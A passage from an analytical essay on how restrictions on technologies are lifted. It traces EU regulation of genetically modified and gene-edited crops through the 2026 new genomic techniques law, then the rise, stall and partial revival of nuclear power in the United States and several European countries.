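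Their declaration set a condition for lifting the halt, and the EU met it. Directive 2001/18, which replaced the 1990 law, required an environmental risk assessment for each GM organism, monitoring after its release, and permit renewal at least every ten years. Two regulations in 2003 added rules on labeling and tracing. In May 2004 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a GM sweet corn for import, which ended the halt after about six years. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, chose a formal moratorium and has repeatedly renewed it.

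As with recombinant DNA, the rules that replaced the halt were stricter than those before it. But the EU did not start loosening its rules within three years, as NIH had. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that preparing an application often costs several tens of millions of euros. Usually only large multinational companies can afford that, and even they had little reason to expect an answer to their applications.

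The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated an undeclared moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delay" to 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also found that six countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not consider whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require permits for them. Since the EU had already resumed approvals, the ruling changed little. Canada and Argentina later settled in return for regular talks.

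Approval of a crop also requires a vote by the member states. The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser, first assesses the application, and the Commission drafts a decision. Approving or rejecting the draft takes a qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant at least 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If governments representing 40 percent of the population are in favor, 40 percent are against and the rest abstain, neither side has the majority it needs. Votes on GM crops have deadlocked year after year. The decision then returns to the Commission, which has usually approved imports but left applications for cultivation unanswered.

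One of these applications came from the seed company Pioneer, which asked in 2001 to sell farmers an insect-resistant maize called 1507. The Food Safety Authority gave a favorable opinion, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. When ministers discussed the maize in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it and 5 supported it, but the opponents fell short of the majority they needed to reject it. The Commission could then have approved the maize but did not.

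Governments also wanted to keep out MON 810, a maize that the EU had approved in 1998. It contains a bacterial gene for a protein that kills the European corn borer, whose caterpillars tunnel through the stalks. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that a country could not require its own permit for a crop with European approval (Genetic Literacy Project, *Highest European court confirms GM crop rights*, 2012). France had banned the maize under an emergency clause. Its highest administrative court struck down that ban in 2011 and a replacement in 2013, and the government issued a new ban each time.

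In 2015 the EU gave these governments a lawful way to opt out. A government can ask for its territory to be left out of a crop's permit, and it need not give a reason unless the company holding the permit objects within 30 days. If the company objects, the government has to justify the ban, but it can cite farm policy or land use and need not show that the crop is dangerous. Seventeen countries and parts of two others used the law against MON 810 that year, and its maker, Monsanto, did not object. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the law after an Italian farmer planted the maize anyway, according to the court's press release (2026).

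Supporters of the opt-out hoped that governments able to ban a crop at home would stop blocking it elsewhere in the EU. But in 2017 the governments deadlocked again over maize 1507 and another GM maize, and the EU has approved no GM crop for cultivation since the opt-out became law.

The EU has approved only one GM crop for cultivation since 1998. This was Amflora, a potato that the German company BASF designed to produce starch for paper and glue. BASF first applied in the 1990s, won approval in 2010 and gave up on the potato in 2012. A court annulled the approval the following year. MON 810 covered about 148,000 hectares in 2013, nearly all of it in Spain. That was less than 0.1% of the roughly 175 million hectares of GM crops worldwide. By 2023, Europe's GM area had fallen to about 50,000 hectares.

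### The evidence on safety and yields

European officials had plenty of evidence, because farmers in the Americas and Asia had grown GM crops on a huge scale since 1996 and the EU had funded a great deal of research itself. In 2010 the Commission published *A Decade of EU-Funded GMO Research*, which summarized 50 projects costing €200 million. Including earlier work, it drew on more than 130 projects by over 500 research groups across 25 years. It concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The Commission was not a neutral judge, because it wanted a European biotechnology industry, but its critics could not claim that the risks had not been studied.

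*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the US National Academies, similarly found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe to eat than food from other crops. The committee examined more than 900 publications, including animal feeding studies and chemical analyses of the crops. It also compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease and other illnesses in North America, where people had eaten GM food for 20 years, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no difference that GM food would explain. A comparison of whole populations could miss a small effect, so the other studies matter more.

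In a widely publicized 2012 article, however, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumors in rats fed GM maize. The journal retracted it a year later because the groups of rats were too small to support its conclusions, though another journal republished it. The EU then funded a two-year feeding study with larger groups, which found no harm from the maize.

The benefits of GM crops are less certain than their safety. Klümper and Qaim's *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014) combined 147 studies and found that GM crops raised yields by an average of 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent. Most of these gains came from insect-resistant crops. Crops designed to survive weedkiller raised yields by about 9 percent and did not clearly reduce pesticide use. Some of the studies compared farmers who had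 chosen GM seed with farmers who had not, and better farmers may have been the first to choose it.

Gains were also larger in developing countries, where farmers had often lost more of their crop to insects. The National Academies found no sign that GM crops had made average American yields rise faster. The average of 22 percent is therefore probably too high for Europe. The corn borer does serious damage in Spain's Ebro valley, but a Danish or Irish farmer would have gained little from MON 810, so many governments could ban it at almost no cost to their own farmers.

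### Had the reason faded or changed?

The reviews addressed health, but opponents had other concerns, of which herbicide use was perhaps the best supported. Farmers can spray a whole field of crops that tolerate glyphosate, a common weedkiller, and the weeds that survive multiply. In 2012 the agronomist Charles Benbrook estimated that such crops had increased American herbicide use by 239 million kilograms over 16 years, while insect-resistant crops had cut insecticide use by 56 million kilograms. Weight is a crude measure, since glyphosate is less toxic than some of the chemicals it replaced. But the National Academies agreed that resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers.

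Opponents also objected to patents, which let a company forbid farmers to save and replant its seed. Organic farmers worried about coexistence, meaning whether GM and other crops could grow in the same district without mixing. Pollen from a GM field can drift into a neighbor's organic maize, and even if the pollen is harmless, the neighbor may lose the higher organic price. Many people wanted to know what they were eating. From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold a clearly labeled GM tomato purée that was cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well until the chains withdrew it in 1999. Some shoppers evidently disliked the lack of choice more than the technology.

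By 2010 the health rationale had largely faded, at least for most scientists who had reviewed the evidence. It had never been the only rationale, since the five governments that announced the halt in 1999 had asked for labels and traceability as well as better risk assessment. The 2015 law let governments forbid a crop for reasons unrelated to safety, even if the EU's own scientists considered it safe. Governments no longer needed to raise a health objection, so a company could not rule out a ban by proving its maize harmless.

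Some scientists do not accept that the danger has faded. The Slovak Academy of Sciences issued a statement supporting the 2026 law, but some of its own members signed an appeal against the law. ENSSER, a network of critical scientists, replied to the statement in *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation* (2026). Opponents have a stronger argument when they say that a general finding cannot show every future crop to be safe. Each new gene could in principle produce a toxin or an allergen. That justifies testing new GM plants, but it is a poor reason to leave a favorable assessment unanswered for more than a decade.

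### Who paid for the restriction and who profited

The companies that lost most from the restriction gave up on growing GM crops in Europe. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops solely for Europe. In 2013 Monsanto announced that it would withdraw its pending applications to grow new GM crops in the EU. This made repeal less likely, because the firms with the strongest reason to fight the restriction now had less to gain from ending it. The scientists and breeders who stayed could not easily point to products that the rules were keeping off the market.

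Other businesses adapted to the restriction and came to depend on it. Supermarkets had promised GM-free products since the late 1990s, and German and Austrian producers later built a large market for milk, eggs and meat from animals raised on GM-free feed. They had to find separate suppliers and pay for inspections. In Coate and Morris's model, such spending gives firms a new reason to defend a policy, and the industry did defend this one. The German industry association, VLOG, signed a letter in July 2026 urging Slovakia to challenge the new law in court (*Slovakia considers legal action against EU deregulation of genetic engineering*, 2026). Its Austrian counterpart, ARGE Gentechnik-frei, welcomed Slovakia's decision to sue (*Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung*, 2026).

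Freitas-Groff found no general evidence that policies build their own support, so European GM rules may be an exception. The label makers also had a narrower interest than the model implies. They can sell a GM-free product only if GM products exist and someone tracks them, so they need the tracing and labeling rules more than they need a ban on cultivation.

Most livestock farmers went on using GM feed. A country's opt-out bans growing a crop but does not stop anyone from importing or buying it, as the Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out in the Italian case. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, largely from countries where nearly all soy is genetically modified. Shops do not have to label meat, milk or eggs from animals fed on GM soy. Europe therefore had cheap feed without growing the crops, and most consumers never noticed a cost.

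The EU moved much faster when its rules threatened the feed supply. In 2009 European ports turned away soybean cargoes that contained traces of GM maize not yet approved in the EU. Feed companies and farmers protested against the rule, which raised the price of pork. In 2011 the EU began to tolerate no more than 0.1 percent of such material in feed, but not in food, while an application for approval was pending.

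The restriction also harmed people with no vote in Europe, so counting only the losses inside the EU underestimates the harm. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage. Its president doubted that the maize was safe, and officials also feared that the country would lose its exports to Europe because of GM crops.

### A new technique and an old law

Gene editing let breeders reopen the question without defending the old GM crops. The best-known tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell often makes a small change as it repairs the cut. A breeder can use it, for example, to switch off a gene that makes a plant vulnerable to mildew, and the finished plant need not contain DNA from another species. The same mutation might occur naturally.

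Directive 2001/18 had always exempted plants that breeders made by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals. These methods cause many random mutations, but they were exempted because of their long safety record. A French farmers' union asked the courts whether the exemption also covered newer ways of causing mutations, and in 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that it did not. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed the full GM application, even though plants with thousands of random changes were still exempt.

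The ruling created a de facto ban, because applicants had to supply a laboratory method for identifying the plant, and no test can tell an edited mutation from an identical natural one. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), an article by two legal scholars, describes approval as factually impossible. Other countries were meanwhile approving such plants for sale. Regnault-Roger and colleagues count about ten approved edited varieties in the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines, including a wheat that tolerates powdery mildew.

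In 2019 the EU's governments asked the Commission to study the problem. The Commission reported in April 2021 that the GM rules were unfit for plants made by some of the new methods, and in July 2023 it proposed a law to exempt many of them. Disagreement over patents then delayed the negotiations. The Parliament at first wanted to ban patents on the plants, but Denmark brokered a deal that allowed them, with the Commission to monitor the effects. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, and the Parliament adopted the law on June 17, 2026. The EU published it on June 26 (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*).

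The law covers plants whose breeders have edited their own DNA or added DNA from species they could be crossed with. It sorts them into two categories, based mainly on how much the breeder has changed:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with changes that could also occur in nature or through ordinary breeding | All other plants the law covers |
| Before sale | Officials check that the plant qualifies, without a risk assessment | Risk assessment and authorization under the GM rules, with some adjustments |
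| Labels | On seed only, plus an entry in a public database | On seed and on food |
| National bans on growing | No opt-out | Opt-out remains |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A category 1 plant can have only a limited number of genetic changes. According to Verfassungsblog, breeders may insert or replace up to 20 DNA letters at a time, at no more than three places in a protein-coding sequence. They can delete stretches of any length. The Commission can adjust these limits as the science develops, without a new law, much as NIH gave itself a procedure for revising its guidelines.

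Plants designed to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. The Parliament asked for this exclusion, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026). Nearly all GM crops grown worldwide have one or both traits, so companies cannot use the easier route for edited versions of the crops Europe had resisted. The exclusion directly addresses opponents' worry about weedkiller, but opponents who wanted labels on food got no such rule.

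Category 1 plants also avoid the vote that had blocked the older crops. Officials only have to decide whether a plant meets the criteria. If the decision goes to the EU level, the Commission consults the member states but does not need a majority of them to agree. Under the old voting rule, the same governments could have deadlocked over each plant.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) keeps the older kind of GM crop, which carries genes from species it cannot cross with, under the old rules. It explains that the added genes might carry specific risks and that there is "no indication" that the requirements need to change at present. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the deadlock over maize 1507, unless legislators thought the system was working as they wanted. The law could be evidence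 that Europe still supports the restriction, although the Commission never gave legislators a repeal to vote on. A bill that included one might well have failed.

In 1992, when GM crops were new, the European consumers' organization BEUC told the Commission that it could accept a faster procedure for some products once regulators had experience assessing them. Verfassungsblog treats the 2026 law as meeting that condition. Yet most of the experience since 1992 came from crops with foreign genes, while the EU used it to justify easing the rules for a different kind of plant, and crops with foreign genes have yet to receive the same relief.

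Opponents describe the outcome similarly. *Review 606*, a newsletter from the campaign site GMWatch, says the industry could not roll back the restrictions on existing GM crops but won its case for the new ones. Exempting a new technique was politically easier because its supporters could agree that the old crops deserved strict rules while arguing that edited plants were different. They also had allies that Monsanto had lacked. According to Inf'OGM, some thirty trade bodies wrote to the Parliament in May to support the law, including Copa-Cogeca, which represents farmers and their cooperatives.

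The exemption may make the older restriction last longer. Companies that can sell edited plants have less reason to spend money fighting for those with foreign genes. People who get used to edited wheat may stop caring whether a crop contains foreign genes, but the law gives regulators no new evidence about the older crops and sets no date for reconsidering them.

### The wait and the lawsuits

The new law entered into force on July 16, 2026, but it applies only from July 17, 2028, and edited plants remain under the old GM rules until then, according to the European Commission. Officials need the time to write the detailed procedures. The new rules will therefore first apply ten years after the court ruling, although the Commission concluded less than three years after the ruling that the old rules were unsuitable.

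Slovakia decided on September 2 to challenge the law. Prime Minister Robert Fico said there was no evidence that the plants were harmless and that "we don't know what it could do to people", according to TASR's *PM Fico*. A second group, led by a German organic plant breeder, sued in the EU's General Court. Both cases were on the courts' official register by September 23, GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported.

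The consumer group SAFE (2026) supports Slovakia's argument that the 2018 ruling makes all edited plants GM organisms, so the EU must regulate them as such. On its own this argument seems weak, because the court was interpreting a law passed by the Parliament and the member states, which can pass a different one. The plaintiffs may do better with the precautionary principle, which is in the EU's founding treaties, so legislators cannot simply amend it. But in the Italian maize case the court stressed that legislators have wide discretion over GM crops. That helped governments that wanted a ban, and it could now help defend an exemption.

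The German group must first show that it is entitled to sue, which a member state does not have to do. The group's lawyer, Gerd Winter, is quoted in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* calling the high threshold a problem. Neither case automatically suspends the law, but a breeder deciding whether to invest still has to consider that the court might annul the law. Opponents of deregulation have already won in Britain, where the High Court in London ruled in June that the government had acted unlawfully in removing mandatory labeling and tracing for gene-edited organisms, as GMWatch reports.

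Even if the EU law survives, European shoppers may not see much difference soon. According to Verfassungsblog, edited products will arrive eventually, perhaps in five years or in fifteen, depending on the product. Friends of the Earth Europe, which opposed the law, said in a statement published by EUbusiness as *New GMOs* (2026) that the new plants had largely disappointed outside Europe and would not be ready for sale in the next few years.

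## Nuclear power: when the ban goes but the industry does not return

Europeans may wait years for edited crops even after the new law applies, and countries that have lifted restrictions on nuclear power have waited much longer for reactors. A plant breeder can start again with a laboratory and some seed, but a nuclear industry needs thousands of experienced engineers, welders and inspectors, factories qualified to make its parts, and investors who will wait ten years or more for any income. The asymmetry argument depends in part on whether such an industry can restart after a long stop.

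A country can reverse a restriction politically, when its government or a majority of voters wants the technology back; legally, when lawmakers remove the rule against it; and industrially, when companies build and run it again. With nuclear power, these reversals have often come years apart, and in most countries where the political reversal has happened, no company has yet built a new reactor.

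### American orders collapsed before the accident

The United States never banned nuclear power, though Barnett and others count its long stall as a de facto ban. People often date the stall from March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. The accident injured nobody, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power.

By then utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. They ordered 41 in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975, two in 1978 and none in the next four years, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). They had canceled 100 reactors by the end of 1982, 52 of them before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013), who counted cancellations up to 2010, found that 40 percent came before the accident.

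Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, dates the end of the boom to 1974. By September of that year utilities had postponed 70 reactors and canceled nine, and they never finished any reactor ordered after 1973. Licensing was getting faster at the time. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, had cut the wait for a construction permit to 19 months.

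Utilities had ordered reactors on the assumption that Americans' use of electricity would keep growing by about 7 percent a year, as it had until the early 1970s. At that rate, it would double every ten years. But after the oil embargo of 1973, growth fell to 2.6 percent a year. Interest rates also rose, reaching about 21 percent in 1980, and some utilities paid more than $1 million a day in interest on unfinished plants. These figures come from *What Can Be Done to Revive the Nuclear Option?* (1989), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

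Utilities cited lower demand forecasts as a reason for canceling about half of the 100 reactors, and trouble raising money for 44. They cited changing or uncertain regulation for 37, but never as the only reason. In the same years they canceled 39 plants that would have burned coal, oil or gas, which nuclear rules cannot explain. But those plants had only about a fifth of the capacity of the canceled reactors, so the recession was probably not the only cause of the reactor cancellations.

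By 1978, orders for nuclear plants had already fallen from 41 a year to two. Heninger, who attributed the long halt in construction to ordinary regulation, imagined surprising a listener that year with news of the halt, but a listener who followed the industry would have known about the fall in orders and might have guessed that the cause was financial.

### Why the reactors became so expensive

Regulation still raised costs a great deal. GAO counted 11 official guides on how to meet licensing requirements in 1970 and about 370 by early 1989. New rules often applied to plants already half built. A designer who knows in advance that a new rule requires an extra pipe to pass through a beam can leave a hole for it, but once the beam is in place, somebody has to cut it, strengthen it or redesign the piping while other crews wait. Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction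 Cost So Much?* (2023) cites a 1980 study that attributed to regulation a 176 percent rise in the cost of a plant between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

Regulators wrote many of the rules after discovering real hazards. Early designers had largely ignored earthquakes and tornadoes. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables that controlled safety equipment. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator in 1975, issued no operating licenses for ten months while it worked out what had gone wrong. Reactors that opened in the early 1970s took less than seven years to complete on average, while those that opened in 1985 took more than fourteen. The average cost per kilowatt rose from $388 to $2,693, or nearly threefold after adjusting for general inflation.

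The utilities also managed many projects badly. By the late 1980s, 54 of them were running 110 reactors, nearly every one different, so each company had to learn the business for itself. A 1980 survey of workers on nuclear sites, described by the Institute for Progress, found that they lost nearly six hours a week redoing work and eleven waiting for materials and tools. Changing rules caused some of the rework, but they do not easily explain the waiting.

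One plant in Georgia shows how the blame for rising costs might divide. In 1971 Georgia Power expected two reactors at its Vogtle site to cost about $1.3 billion, and by 1989 it expected to spend almost $9 billion. The company attributed $2.2 billion of the increase, less than 30 percent, to new rules. It had an incentive to blame the rules, since the state would not let it charge customers for its own mistakes. The state's utility commission refused to let the company recover almost $1 billion that the commission attributed to poor management.

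Reactors do not inevitably become more expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. It shows that costs rose much less steeply in many countries than in the United States, and in some periods fell. In South Korea they fell continuously. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the same title notes that one Korean company designs, builds, owns and operates the country's reactors. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus wrote that costs soared after Three Mile Island and that the United States stopped building reactors as a result, but the record of reactor orders contradicts the second claim.

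Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) disputed the study in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They noted that in recent decades only South Korea showed falling costs, and that its figures came from the utility without an independent audit. They also objected that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out the interest that builds up during construction.

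Overnight cost excludes interest, so it hides much of the cost of delay. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $1 billion, and the company borrows the money at 10 percent in equal amounts at the start of each year of construction. It will owe about $340 million in interest if construction takes five years, and about $960 million if it takes twelve. Koomey and colleagues agreed that the accident had raised costs through extra rules and longer construction. They disputed only the claim that it had killed the industry.

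Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that costs rose even among plants of the same standard design. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. They also traced why the cost of the containment building, which surrounds the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Roughly 30 percent of that increase came from direct interference with the work for safety reasons, about as much from research and new designs, and the remaining 40 percent or so from on-site work that became slower without any rule directly requiring it.

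The 30 percent figure is probably too low for safety as a whole, since engineers changed some designs to make reactors safer. But the containment building makes up only 3 or 4 percent of a plant's cost. The Institute for Progress cites the 30 percent as a minimum for the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988, which goes beyond what Eash-Gates and colleagues showed.

The two causes also made each other worse. In the example above, the seven-year delay adds about $620 million in interest at 10 percent, but only about $125 million at 3 percent. Regulators caused some of the delay and the economy raised the interest rate, so the extra cost can't be divided exactly between them. Regulation was clearly a major cause of the American stall, but not the only one. Even if the government had cut the rules back to their 1970 level, utilities would still have had too little demand and too much debt.

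### Vogtle and the loss of practice

In the late 1980s, a company needed one license to build a reactor and another to run it, and opponents could reopen the case once the plant was finished. In 1989, GAO advised Congress to consider merging the two steps, but warned that legislation alone would probably not bring new reactor orders. The NRC created a combined license that year, and Congress confirmed it in 1992.

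GAO was right about the orders. No American company signed a contract for a new reactor until 2008. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, companies started building no reactors between 1977 and 2013, largely because gas seemed cheaper and they remembered the earlier delays. Congress added generous subsidies in 2005, and companies applied to build more than two dozen reactors, but they started only four and finished two.

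Those two are Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, next to the pair that had cost almost $9 billion. Georgia Power had planned reactors with the same numbers in 1971 and canceled them in 1974. The company expected to open the new ones in 2016 and 2017 at a total cost of about $14 billion. They opened in July 2023 and April 2024, each about seven years late, and cost about $35 billion. The owners of the other two reactors, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

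Regulation caused some of the trouble at Vogtle. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of the design, the NRC required it to change the outer building to withstand an aircraft strike. But the builders also began with an incomplete design, a factory in Louisiana delivered prefabricated sections late and with defects, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Most of this happened after the project received its combined license.

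There is no agreed figure for how much of the overrun came from lost skills and suppliers. The Institute for Progress partly blames a contractor unprepared for nuclear work, and mentions a six-month delay over misplaced steel bars. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and Summer installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. They list gaps in skills and training among the possible causes. But productivity on nuclear sites had already plunged between 1979 and 1980, when the industry had plenty of experienced workers, so inexperience can explain only part of the slow pace.

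France never banned nuclear power and had built dozens of reactors by the 1990s, but it then went years without starting one. When it began another at Flamanville in 2007, the builders struggled with concrete and welding. The reactor started supplying electricity in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the original cost estimate. A country can apparently lose its skill at building reactors during any long gap in construction, whether or not a restriction caused the gap. China, Japan and South Korea, which kept building, have finished their reactors faster than the world average since 1990.

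The suppliers disappeared more gradually. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, described a study of how reactor makers and their suppliers would fare in three scenarios. In one, orders would resume in 1986. By the time an order did come, American companies could no longer make some of the largest parts, and the reactor vessels for Vogtle came from South Korea. If every country had stopped building in 1979, Georgia Power would have had nowhere to buy them.

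Some of the lost ability came back during the project. Work on the fourth reactor went more smoothly than on the third because the same people were doing it a second time. But no other large reactor was under construction in the United States when they finished, so many of them left for other jobs. The next project will have to train many of its workers again, though it will start with a complete design.

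### Speeding up the American regulator

Congress tried again in July 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate had passed by 88 votes to 2. The act required the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power, lowered fees for companies developing advanced reactors, and set a target of about two years for licensing certain new reactors on existing nuclear sites.

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders that went much further. They gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor, and until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. Trump also directed it to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. He wanted ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and nuclear capacity to quadruple by 2050.

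The NRC has since cut its hourly fee for developers of advanced reactors by more than half. It took 18 months instead of the expected 27 to complete its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, and in September 2026 it issued the first American construction permit for the BWRX-300, a small modular reactor. Critics fear that the regulator is losing its independence, particularly since Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. If they are right, an accident at a hastily approved reactor could lead to stricter rules than the ones Trump removed.

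Faster licensing also solves only part of the problem. A review nine months shorter would have made little difference at Vogtle, which ran seven years late. TerraPower had planned to buy its fuel from Russia, the only commercial supplier, and had to postpone its plant's opening by at least two years after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The United States has found it easier to reopen old plants than to build new ones. In 2025 the NRC allowed the owner of Palisades, a Michigan plant that had closed in 2022, to return it to operating status. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Both owners could consider reopening because the reactors had not yet been dismantled.

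### Germany reversed its policy while it still could

Germany changed course twice before it closed its last reactors. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens banned new plants and limited how much electricity each existing reactor could produce before it had to close. The limits were based on a working life of about 32 years, so the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

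Three months later, in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension for three months and had the oldest reactors shut down. That summer, parliament withdrew the extension and set a closing date for every reactor, the last at the end of 2022.

Barnett cites this moratorium. It did become permanent, but the policy it suspended was only a few months old, and the new law roughly restored the 2002 timetable. Because Germany was returning to an earlier decision, the case is weaker evidence for the power of temporary measures than the phrase "three-month moratorium" suggests.

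The decision was not based on new evidence about German reactors either. The government's reactor safety commission reviewed them that spring and found them better protected against floods and power failures than the plant at Fukushima had been. Merkel, a physicist, said Fukushima had changed her view of the risk because an accident she had thought practically impossible had happened in a technologically advanced country.

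In 2010 and 2011 the government could reverse its policy with a vote, because the plants were running and the staff were in place. Afterward the owners prepared to close the plants by stopping fuel orders, training fewer new operators and planning the demolition. The authorities let the last reactors skip a major safety review because they were due to shut. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion for lost production and wasted investments.

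When Russia cut off gas supplies to Germany in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors running for only three and a half months past their closing deadline. They closed on April 15, 2023, although 59 percent of people in a poll that month thought closing them was wrong. The owners have since begun dismantling the reactors and said they do not want to restart them. A German government that wanted nuclear power back would now have to persuade somebody to build new plants, at a cost nobody faced in 2011.

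### Repeal without new reactors

Italy has also tried to reverse its policy more than once. It was running four reactors when voters voted against nuclear power in 1987. Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to revive nuclear power, but voters repealed it in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. The Senate passed the latest law by 81 votes to 51, and ABC News reports that environmental groups and opposition parties could challenge future projects once sites are proposed.

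The Italian law may reveal how few companies want to build reactors. Industry estimates put the cost of a 300-megawatt small modular reactor at €3 billion to €6 billion, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt. Vogtle, which investors regard as a warning, cost roughly $16,000 per kilowatt. Michele Governatori of ECCO, an Italian climate think tank, welcomed the legal framework but told the news agency that it would show "the limited interest of private investors".

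Switzerland has not even finished repealing its ban on new nuclear plants. Two months after Fukushima, its government decided to phase out nuclear power. Voters approved the plan in 2017, and the ban took effect in January 2018. Parliament voted to lift it on June 18, 2026 (News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*, 2026). Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a popular vote and submitted more than 131,800 (World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors*, 2026). The vote will take place on February 28, 2027 (Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*).

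The Swiss alliance for repeal, which includes the power companies Axpo, Alpiq and BKW, stresses that lifting the ban would only let a company propose a plant and does not mean anyone will build one. This probably makes repeal easier for voters to accept, since they do not have to imagine a reactor near their homes. Switzerland also still has trained operators and a working regulator, because it kept four reactors running. These supply about a third of its electricity and may run for as long as they are safe.

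Belgium passed a law in 2003 that banned new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years. Parliament repealed it in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Two more reactors still closed that autumn, because their owner had long planned to close them and did not want to keep running them. Belgium has kept two others, which it plans to run until 2035.

Swedes voted in 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, to phase out nuclear power eventually. In 2010 the Swedish parliament decided by two votes to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. For years none did, because electricity was cheap, and companies closed four more reactors between 2015 and 2020. Since 2024 companies have also been free to build additional reactors and to use new sites. The state now offers loans and price guarantees to anyone willing to build, but no new reactor has opened in Sweden since 1985.

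| | Political reversal | Legal reversal | Industrial reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress backed easier licensing in 1992 and 2024 | Combined license from 1989, faster reviews since 2024 | Two new reactors, in 2023 and 2024 |
| Germany | 2010, until Fukushima | Longer reactor lives in 2010, withdrawn in 2011 | None. The last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Italy | 2008, and again in 2023 | A 2009 law that voters threw out in 2011, and a framework law in September 2026 | None |
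| Switzerland | Government proposal in August 2025 | Parliament's vote of June 2026, subject to the popular vote of February 2027 | No new reactors, but four old ones still run |
| Belgium | 2022 | May 2025 | No new reactors, but two old ones have longer lives |
| Sweden | 2009 | 2011, widened in 2024 | No new reactors |

The United States is the only one of these countries where a company has finished a new reactor since the rules eased, and that took 34 years from the first combined-license rule. One case is too few to calculate an average delay, and several of the repeals are too recent for anyone to have built a reactor yet. Sweden is the most informative case without a new reactor, because its law has allowed replacement reactors since 2011 and the country never stopped running its old ones.

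### What changed governments' minds

Governments seldom cited new safety evidence as their main reason for repeal. In Italy, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government pointed to rising electricity demand, climate targets and the danger of depending on foreign energy after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Swiss energy minister, Albert Rösti, told parliament that the country needed the nuclear option to guarantee its long-term supply, according to Euronews' *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants* (2026). Within a month of the invasion, Belgium decided to keep its two newest reactors. American politicians of both parties now talk about the electricity that data centers will need.

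Evidence about safety had little visible effect on the bans. In 2014 a United Nations scientific committee reported that it expected no detectable rise in cancer among the Japanese public from Fukushima's radiation, but Swiss voters still approved their ban in 2017. By common estimates, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and this was already true when most of the bans began.

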